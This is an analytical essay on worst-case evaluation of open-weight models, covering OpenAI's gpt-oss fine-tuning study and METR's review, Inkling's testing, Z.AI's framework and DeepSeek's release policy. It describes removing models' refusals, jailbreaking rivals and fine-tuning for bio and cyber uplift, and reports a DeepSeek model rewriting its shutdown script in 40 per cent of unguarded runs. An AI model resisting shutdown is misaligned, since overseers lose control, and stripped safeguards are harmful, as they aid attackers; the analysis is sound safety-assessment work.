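Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's earlier closed model o3, whose refusals they had also removed, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines their comparisons with the expert scores in the two documents. A fifth of the experts exceeded the 80th-percentile score.

| Test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
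|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting: knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two expert scores | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median), 54% (80th percentile) | Below both | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
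| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts | Lower | Significantly above all three |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it outscored the experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed a capability that an attacker could unlock. The result is less alarming as a measure of marginal risk, because the three other open-weight models scored about as well once OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get around their refusals.

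The other three tests use harmless questions as a proxy for the skills an attacker would need. The released model already answered these questions, so refusals made little difference, and any improvement had to come mainly from browsing or the biology training.

According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the overall improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. This suggests that an attacker with far less than OpenAI's resources might achieve much of the same improvement, because removing refusals takes little effort and gpt-oss can already use a browser when it is released.

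The model was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on this task. ProtocolQA tests this with 108 questions about published protocols containing deliberate mistakes. Each question describes what went wrong in the laboratory and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI took the questions from an existing multiple-choice test and made them harder by removing the answer options. It also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience.

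For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, experts wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then described the result of getting a step wrong. This makes it better than ProtocolQA at separating laboratory understanding from memory or web search. Twelve experts provided the human scores on 52 questions.

A test of this size gives only a rough estimate of how far a model is from the expert level. If a model answered each question once and its true success rate was 36.4 per cent, the standard error of its score would be about

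√(0.364 × 0.636 / 52) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

Answering each question several times would reduce the error, but would not make 52 questions a broad sample of laboratory problems.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on only one test, Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, by one point. That lead is best treated as a tie, especially since OpenAI reports in the model card that o3 still had the highest score on that test.

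OpenAI also tried using more computing time on each question by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer. This did not improve performance on Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. The tests covered knowledge of selected human pathogens, methods in molecular biology, virology problems, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

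For that comparison, OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that seemed to run on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI knew little about how Perplexity had modified or equipped the model, so the gap of 3 to 5 points is uncertain.

SecureBio's wider assessment included biological design tasks and manual red teaming. OpenAI reports that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1 on these tasks but remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 holds for this wider assessment and for most of OpenAI's own tests, but not for the average of SecureBio's four question sets.

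### The results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning added much less in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional capture-the-flag challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. These scores count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts.

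OpenAI also used five simulated computer networks, in which the model had to find weaknesses and combine them into a complete attack. OpenAI rated four as easy and one as medium. Without help, every model scored zero on all five. Wallace and colleagues expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all of them, though they had not tested any people.

OpenAI offers several explanations for the small improvement. The original model had never refused a request in the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing also contributed little, since the trained model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases and found information that helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most failures involved general problems with long tasks, such as waiting too long for a command to finish, misusing tools, or giving up on a promising approach. The model had already been trained extensively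 on long tasks before this experiment.

OpenAI then tried other ways of bringing out hacking ability:

- It trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a precursor of o3.
- It had the model propose several next steps at a time and choose the best.
- It gave the model more attempts at each challenge.

None of these methods raised the score by more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss to o3's level.

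To estimate what a very persistent attacker could achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's success rate over repeated attempts:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α describes how much each extra attempt helps. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, as in the formula for Meta's pass@10 threshold. A smaller α means the model tends to fail in the same way again. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to 10 independent ones.

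OpenAI's researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for an attacker who searches published code for flaws on a private machine. It would be much riskier on someone else's live network, where hundreds of failed attempts could attract attention.

The cyber result is evidence about the training OpenAI tried. The 264 challenges included many on cryptography but none on previously unknown flaws in real software. In a later experiment by Xiaomi, reinforcement learning on cyber tasks gave a smaller model a much larger gain. The models and tests differ too much for the Xiaomi result to refute OpenAI's estimate, but it is a reason not to assume that cyber fine-tuning always adds little.

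### The role of filtered pretraining data

OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data for harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge. It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets.

To test whether the second measure had removed useful knowledge, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had not had the same reduction but scored about the same on general tests. After both models had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did no worse in biology, so the researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

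This is much weaker filtering than in *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to remove expert knowledge of the target subjects altogether. A model that sees half as many biology texts may still learn most of the facts, since many texts repeat one another. The comparison is not evidence that thorough filtering fails, and it is also indirect, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways.

Wallace and colleagues also infer that an attacker may gain little by pretraining the model on more biology, because halving the biology data did not hurt it. They did not test this and list it as a limitation, since restoring the documents that the filters had removed might add more knowledge than reinforcement learning could. Their worst-case estimate therefore leaves out one of the more obvious ways to undo filtering, even though the attacker they described could have afforded to try it.

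The comparison shows that data filtering was not a proven safeguard. OpenAI's case for release depended on how capable the model was after fine-tuning rather than on showing that it lacked dangerous knowledge.

### Two conclusions and one decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

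OpenAI seems to have based its decision mainly on the first conclusion, though neither document says so explicitly. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models. With an open release, most of those safeguards would have been lost once someone downloaded the weights. If gpt-oss had reached High, the existence of similar open-weight models would not have met that commitment. OpenAI describes the question about other open-weight models as an additional one, which it chose to ask even though gpt-oss had not reached High.

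Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI could do little about misuse once the weights were public. They wrote in their original abstract that the results had "contributed to our decision to release the model". In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they instead concluded that the net new harm from the release was limited.

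The conclusion about High depends largely on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High, since a model no more capable than o3 should be below High too. This reasoning is sound if the tests rank the two models correctly and that judgment was right.

The biology assessment left little room for error. OpenAI had recently begun treating its ChatGPT Agent model as High in this area, and o3 was close to that threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3's average score on SecureBio's tests and scored higher than the experts on Gryphon Free Response. The strongest support for the judgement that it could not yet give a novice enough help was that it was worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. The case that gpt-oss was below High was stronger in cybersecurity, because even o3 was well below that level.

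OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little beyond other open-weight models depended partly on timing. At first, OpenAI mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1, and gpt-oss would have been a larger advance if it had been released a few weeks earlier. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and when OpenAI added them to the comparison, it found that they had narrowed the gap.

OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser and extra biology training but tested the other open-weight models without either. Those models would probably have scored higher with both, so the true gap between them and gpt-oss may be smaller than the measured one. This makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more convincing.

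On TroubleshootingBench, however, the one test of protocols that nobody could look up, both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals. If this is the most realistic of the four tests, counting the tests on which another open-weight model came close understates what the release added. Wallace and colleagues concede that gpt-oss may have added a little new biological capability, and they warn that many small additions could eventually bring open-weight models to High.

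### METR's review

Before the final tests, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method. They were SecureBio; Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws; and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) published an account of its part in October, more than two months after the release.

OpenAI showed the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned version of o4-mini. The draft's preliminary results were also for o4-mini, so METR made its recommendations before it had seen any results for gpt-oss. METR also questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting that OpenAI says lasted an hour.

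OpenAI restricted in advance what reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and involve either better elicitation of dangerous capabilities or additional tests. OpenAI also had to be able to implement it within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These limits made the advice practical, but they excluded anything that required a long study or a substantially later release.

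METR made 17 recommendations: seven about elicitation, six for further tests, one for a mitigation, and three for other information. The table shows the six high-urgency recommendations and how METR judged OpenAI's response to them.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Corrected a version that had overestimated performance and tested all models again | Implemented |
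| Train on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added practice in finding errors in protocols | Implemented |
| Show how scores change with more computing time per question | Published a plot | Implemented |
| State the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and data | Added a description to the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only not to refuse | Implemented |
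| Explain the criteria for High and why they include ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA adds but did not publish the criteria | Partially addressed |

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline. An error in it could have changed whether OpenAI rated a model High. METR's first two recommendations made the result more reliable. Correcting the test removed an overestimate of the models' ability, and the new training data gave gpt-oss a better chance of doing well, so its failure to reach the expert baseline was stronger evidence of a real limit. OpenAI also created TroubleshootingBench in response to the reviewers, and o3 scored below the expert level on that test too.

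METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for when a model counts as High, such as which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI told METR that it considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence together. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

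Outsiders can therefore check many of the reasons OpenAI gave, but not the rule it used to reach a decision from them. For example, Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting has two expert scores, 63 and 80 per cent. According to OpenAI, all the tested models exceeded the first and none exceeded the second, so whether such a result counts towards High depends on which score OpenAI uses. METR would prefer published thresholds that stay the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests OpenAI could share any updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

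### What OpenAI declined

OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. It acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as high-urgency. It explains why it declined the other three high-urgency recommendations but does not say which reviewers made them.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to generate several attempts on every test and select the best. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this on some tests and expected little further improvement. This was plausible for the tests it had tried, but an attacker could use the method on any task.

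Another recommendation was to leave ProtocolQA out of the criteria for High because it covered the problems of real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test provided the same information, so removing it would leave a major gap. The objection has some force, since the ProtocolQA result was also one of the main reasons gpt-oss was not rated High. But a flawed test of an important skill was still better than none, and TroubleshootingBench later provided a second measure.

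The reviewer's third recommendation was to measure how well attackers could do by using open and closed models together. An attacker could put most questions to a stronger closed model and use gpt-oss only for the ones that model refuses. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in most of its tests, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a good reason not to use those tests, but it leaves the danger unmeasured. A model weaker than o3 overall could still be useful for the parts of a plan that o3 refuses.

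METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The recommendation on criteria, which METR regards as only partially addressed, may explain the difference. The totals for all reviewers do not quite fit METR's either. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent, other reviewers made only five, too few to include the six remaining urgent ones. OpenAI and METR must have divided or labelled some recommendations differently, so the reasons given for each decision are more informative than the totals.

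### What the review covered and left out

METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partially addressed all six urgent recommendations. It did not endorse the release, because OpenAI had not asked it to judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also did not assess the model's overall abilities. It considered only whether OpenAI had explained its criteria for High clearly and gathered the evidence appropriately, not whether the criteria were valid.

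The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. Someone with few resources could then misuse the more capable model. OpenAI's study covers biological ability that arises as a by-product of harmless training, but only within its assumed budget and expertise.

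METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. METR originally compared the published paper with the earlier draft when discussing the criteria for High. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. Readers therefore cannot tell how the two versions differ on the point that concerned METR most.

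Even so, the review improved the study before OpenAI made its decision. METR's recommendations led OpenAI to correct a test, use more relevant training data and distinguish more clearly between refusal and inability. OpenAI might have missed all three improvements on its own, and outsiders would have struggled to notice that from the published results.

### Later commentary and reuse

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the gpt-oss document "a unique model card". He wrote that developers had historically ignored the challenges of open models, including malicious fine-tuning. That was largely true for Llama 2, though Google had acknowledged the danger in its first Gemma report.

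OpenAI later applied the same estimate to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models to classify content according to a policy the user supplies. In its technical report, OpenAI reasoned that the earlier worst-case work also covered the new models because it had not trained them on any additional biology or cybersecurity data.

The inference is reasonable as far as the new training is concerned. An attacker could already start from gpt-oss, and there is little reason to expect that training it to classify content would make it a better starting point for biology or hacking. But reusing the estimate does not test it again. If a better fine-tuning method made the original gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI found, the estimate for gpt-oss-safeguard would also be too low.

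## Inkling, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek: assessments and release rules of 2026

In 2026, a few other developers adopted parts of the method OpenAI had used to study gpt-oss. Thinking Machines trained the refusals out of its Inkling models and tested the modified models, but reported no attempt to make them better at causing harm. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, helped write a framework that treats adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary test. DeepSeek published a release policy that sets a weaker standard, according to press reports.

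The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent of them (about 31), according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

### Inkling's refusal scores

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released Inkling on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model accepts text, images and audio, and has 975 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the full version needs at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory and a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes, so few individuals could run either at home. The company also released a second model, Inkling-Small. It promotes both models as adaptable to customers' own work and sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker.

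The model card reports scores for Inkling and several rival models on three refusal tests. The adversarial part of FORTRESS contains harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals, and the benign part contains harmless requests that resemble them. StrongREJECT contains more direct harmful requests. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
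|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

All of these models score above 98 per cent on StrongREJECT, so it barely separates them. Their adversarial scores vary widely, and Inkling's is the highest of the six open-weight models, just ahead of Nemotron's. Those scores are useful to a company choosing a model for a public chatbot, but nearly irrelevant to someone who intends to retrain the model, as experiments by Yang and colleagues showed in 2023.

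Thinking Machines does not present the scores as evidence that release was safe. It reports in the card that Inkling sometimes complies with role-play and indirectly worded requests, and it recommends adding filters such as Llama Guard "rather than relying on the model's refusals alone". This advice, like Meta's in 2023, is therefore for companies that want the products they build to behave well.

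Thinking Machines addresses hostile users in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay dated 31 July, about two weeks after Inkling's release. The essay states that refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release", so the case for releasing Inkling had to rest on something other than refusals.

### The fine-tuning study

Inkling was not among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines assessed its marginal risk, meaning whether its weights would add material risk to what existing open-weight models already posed. The company considered it important but insufficient to find that Inkling did not advance dangerous capabilities, because a model can also make an existing capability easier to use, for example by accepting images and speech or by being easy to customise.

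Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, to see what removing the safeguards would do. It then ran its internal tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons on these versions. The tests covered both knowledge and the ability to apply it in realistic settings. The company reports that the modified versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

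The company published that conclusion and a short description of the method. It did not publish the following:

- the modified models' scores, or the scores of the original Inkling on the same tests,
- how often the modified models still refused,
- the amount and kind of training they received,
- which models it compared them with, and whether it had removed those models' refusals too.

The most important omission is the refusal rate. If the training had removed only half the refusals, the tests would have understated what the model could do, and the reassuring result would partly reflect the refusals that remained. A figure like the one OpenAI gave for its modified gpt-oss would show whether this happened.

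It is less serious that the company didn't say how it handled the comparison models. If it compared a fully compliant Inkling with rivals that still refused, the rivals would have scored lower than an attacker could get them to score, and Inkling would have looked more dangerous by comparison than it was. That would make the finding of no added risk more convincing. But without the scores, nobody outside the company can tell how close "comparable" was.

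Thinking Machines also uses "uplift" loosely. Neither document describes a study in which people attempted a task with and without the model, so the result is about how the models themselves performed on tests.

### Trained to comply, but not trained for harm

Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for its fine-tuning study, but for Inkling, the essay describes only the first step of that framework, removing refusals. It does not describe the further training in biology and hacking.

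This may have made little difference in biology, because removing refusals and adding a web browser had accounted for most of gpt-oss's improvement. The comparison holds only if the modified Inkling could also search the web, and the company does not say whether it could.

The gap is larger in cybersecurity. If Inkling was as willing to attempt cyber tasks as gpt-oss had been, its modified version was bound to perform about as well as the original, so the study showed almost nothing about how much an attacker could improve it. Testing the model after further training would have been informative, because the effect of such training is hard to predict, as the different results for gpt-oss and Xiaomi's small model suggest.

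Thinking Machines listed capacity for customisation among the things that might make Inkling more dangerous than its general ability suggests. The direct way to measure this effect is to customise the model for a dangerous task. The omission of such a test is odd because the company was well equipped to run one.

There is better public support for the claim that Inkling added little. Other open-weight models beat it on many of the ordinary capability tests in its model card. GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 per cent to Inkling's 63.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 80.0 to 77.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems. An attacker who wanted a model for writing malicious code could already download one that was better at programming than Inkling. This argument does not depend on refusals, and outsiders can repeat the tests. But it is indirect, because skill at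 repairing software is only a rough guide to skill at attacking it.

The card's audio tests don't support the argument that an equally capable open model already existed, because Inkling is the only open-weight model with scores in them. Thinking Machines did test Inkling with harmful prompts in text, image and audio across 17 languages. It says the results were in line with those of other open-weight models, but again didn't publish them.

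### Four outside testers

Four organisations had access to Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break its developer's rules. Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI, which had published the toolkit for measuring the safety gap, tried to elicit dangerous CBRN and cyber abilities. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

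Thinking Machines summarises all four by saying that the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, "where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. According to the essay, an attacker can remove those safeguards. Comparing them is still sensible for Handshake AI's work, since a distressed teenager will be talking to the unmodified model or to some company's version of it. For CBRN and cyber, only the finding about capabilities is relevant to the decision to publish the weights.

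The company says it gave the testers access to Inkling but does not mention giving them the versions trained to comply. FAR.AI could have removed the refusals itself if it had the weights, but the essay doesn't specify what kind of access it had. None of the four has given its own public account, whereas METR gave one for gpt-oss. The Inkling documents name the reviewers and the subjects they covered, which is more than Google did for the first Gemma, but readers must rely on the company's summary of the findings.

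### Releasing in stages

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access gradually. A release might begin with API access for selected defenders, continue with monitored public access, and end with open weights if the evidence supports it. Hosted fine-tuning is an intermediate stage, in which customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. The reasoning is still sound, because the company would learn how people misuse a modifiable model while it could still intervene.

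Thinking Machines says it has not yet answered the difficult question of what should count as enough evidence to move on. It promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

In a statement of 14 August 2026, Z.AI cited the risk that others would misuse GLM-5.3 and set out a staged release. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened the API and gave wider access, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and other preparations.

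Staging helped in two ways, whether or not refusals last. Partners could first find and fix the flaws in their own software that GLM-5.3 was able to detect, and Z.AI could stop the release at any point before the last step. Staging could also have revealed dangerous behaviour that the company had missed. But API users can only test the version they are offered, so months of uneventful monitoring would not show what the model could do after retraining. Staging therefore supplements a worst-case test but does not replace it.

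### Z.AI's framework and its own model

In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia AI published their framework for open-weight risk, written by five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. Its testing standard is as demanding as any that a developer has endorsed. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and they call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release".

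Besides fine-tuning, they want developers to consider other changes, including editing the weights, steering the activations, merging the model with another, and training a new model on its outputs. Auditors should have full access to the weights and internal states. They note that an attacker may not need to collect harmful examples, since researchers have prompted safety-tuned models to write the training examples.

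The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, including from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Full release of the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with mitigations | Staged or restricted release, or API access while evaluation continues |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

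Because the condition for green covers modified versions, a developer could not place a model in that zone based on refusal rates. The weak point is that Tse and colleagues also recommend matching the evaluation effort to how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit, while a model well below them needs only "simplified evaluation". They do not say whether a simplified evaluation still includes adversarial fine-tuning. A developer could test only the unmodified version, place the model well below the frontier, and cite that result as a reason to skip adversarial fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning might have shown that the model was closer to the frontier.

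They also call for a developer to repeat the affected tests whenever it materially changes the training data, the later training, the tools the model can use or the way the model is released. Moving from an API to open weights is such a change, so a company could not reuse the assessment of its hosted model unchanged.

In Z.AI's framework, Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release and mention its safety evaluations, but do not say what these involved. They describe no attempt to fine-tune the model for harm or remove its refusals, although the framework calls such testing necessary. The framework would have been the obvious place to mention a test like this, but the omission does not prove that Z.AI skipped it. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 about three months before the framework, so it had not yet publicly endorsed the requirement. The framework does not commit Z.AI to testing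 later models either, since it only makes recommendations to developers in general. The next GLM release will better show whether Z.AI follows them.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek had reportedly been testing its models privately for severe risks since at least 2025. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a person familiar with the matter and noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce such findings. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk management policy, which describes how test results will affect the release of weights.

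The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading models that people can reach only through a controlled service. It then assigns one of three levels. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and IT之家 give these rules:

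| Level | Position in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the global frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict mitigation, tests without guardrails, explicit approval, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless the analysis documents a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

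Rating each area separately is a strength because a model can trail its rivals overall and still lead them in one dangerous skill. An overall ranking would hide that lead, and Meta's inference from Muse Spark to Muse Glimmer had the same weakness.

From L2 upwards, a new ethics committee at DeepSeek must approve the publication of the weights. It has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The committee invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek also requires a model's evaluators to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

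If DeepSeek cannot show a margin for an L3 model, it may postpone the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. Limiting abilities would help if DeepSeek left the relevant material out of training, as Tencent and Moonshot had tried to do, but not if it only trained the model to refuse.

### Filters off is not the same as refusals removed

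DeepSeek requires tests "without guardrails" for candidates for open release, meaning without the filters on its servers that check what users send and what the model returns. DeepSeek switches these filters off before testing because they are not released with the weights. It does not change the weights, so the model keeps whatever refusals it learned in safety tuning.

The difference is clearest if one writes down what a worst-case estimate is after:

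worst case = the largest value of score(m(θ)), over every change m in M

Here θ stands for the released weights, M for all the changes the attacker has the resources to make, including no change at all, and score for the measured harmful ability. A test with the filters off measures only score(θ), the score of the unchanged weights. Developers can also test the model after removing its refusals or training it on dangerous subjects. Each kind of change a developer adds to its tests can raise the highest score found but cannot lower it.

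A model's scores before and after fine-tuning can differ widely. On a test about biological threats, fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's score from zero to above that of the human experts. Switching off server filters would not have revealed this, because the refusals were in the weights.

The press accounts agree that DeepSeek requires the weaker test. Exame, TechNode, 刘 and ChinaTechNews all describe testing without the hosted service's protections, and none mentions removing refusals or fine-tuning the model for harm. The accounts differ on when the test applies. 刘 reports that every model proposed for open release must undergo it in all four areas, while IT之家 lists it only among the conditions for L2.

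Testing a model without the provider's guardrails is useful even if the testers don't fine-tune it. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported that one of the company's models had tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, this happened in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent with them. A developer that tested only its hosted service would have measured less than a third of the rate that someone running the weights would see. DeepSeek V4 Pro also had the lowest adversarial score in Thinking Machines' table, at 36 per cent. Because that model is so easy to jailbreak, skilled prompting with the filters off might bring out much of what fine-tuning would. But testing without fine-tuning becomes more misleading as safety tuning improves, because consistent refusals hide more of what the model can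 do.

The policy also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. 刘 gives the example of a model that can deceive people but does not tend to. The distinction is reasonable for loss of control, where the concern is how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave. It matters little for misuse once the weights are public, because an attacker can train the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

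### Levels that move

Since DeepSeek measures new models against other models, the thresholds will rise over time, and a model can get a lower risk level without being any less capable of harm. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a cyber test and the best closed model scores 90. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2 and needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Once DeepSeek publishes it, 70 becomes the new open-weight reference, and a later model that scores 69 counts as L1. If the best closed model improves to 100, a model that scores 95 drops from L3 to L2.

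For L1, this rule applies the marginal-risk argument and shares its usual weakness. If the strongest open-weight model came from a developer with no safety policy and crossed one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek could still publish a slightly weaker model through the ordinary L1 process. It could reply that attackers would use the stronger model instead, which is true for any single release. But a second dangerous model may be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune than the first.

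The level determines how closely DeepSeek examines a model, so a misleading test would have its worst effect here. If refusals lower a candidate's score, the candidate may land in L1 and avoid the red-line analysis. DeepSeek would need to compare all the models in the same condition, preferably with their refusals removed, for the levels to work as intended.

The only fixed limits in DeepSeek's policy are its red lines, which are not numerical. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy draws on the red-line categories in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Z.AI's framework also adopts.

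The safety margin for an L3 model is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains. If DeepSeek measures that risk on unmodified weights, then

actual margin = documented margin − what an attacker can add by modifying the model

and a documented margin that looks comfortable could turn out to be negative. A developer can estimate the last term only by modifying the model. Outsiders will have trouble checking the calculation either way. DeepSeek promises a statement in each model card that lists the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, but ChinaTechNews notes that it does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin. METR had made much the same complaint about OpenAI's criteria for High.

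DeepSeek did not name any model it intended to withhold, and 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such safety promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The policy still gives DeepSeek its first stated reason to keep a model's weights private.

### What the EU Code asks

DeepSeek, Z.AI and Thinking Machines each chose their own tests. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a common standard for companies that sign it, and they can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act exempts openly licensed models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

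Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities or being deceived by it during a test. The Code lists fine-tuning among these methods, along with better prompts, tools and more computing time. Signatories' elicitation efforts must at least match what the relevant misuse actors could manage.

The Code does not say so explicitly, but the last requirement implies that developers must retrain open-weight models when testing them, since an attacker who has the weights can do the same. On this reading, turning off the filters without retraining the model would fall short for any open-weight model with systemic risk. The study of Inkling would come closer, though it is doubtful that training a model only to comply matches what an attacker could achieve by also training it to hack.

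The Code takes the same approach to safeguards, which must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. The developer must also take its release strategy into account. No published method of safety tuning clearly meets that standard for public weights, so a signatory would have to argue mainly from what the model cannot do.

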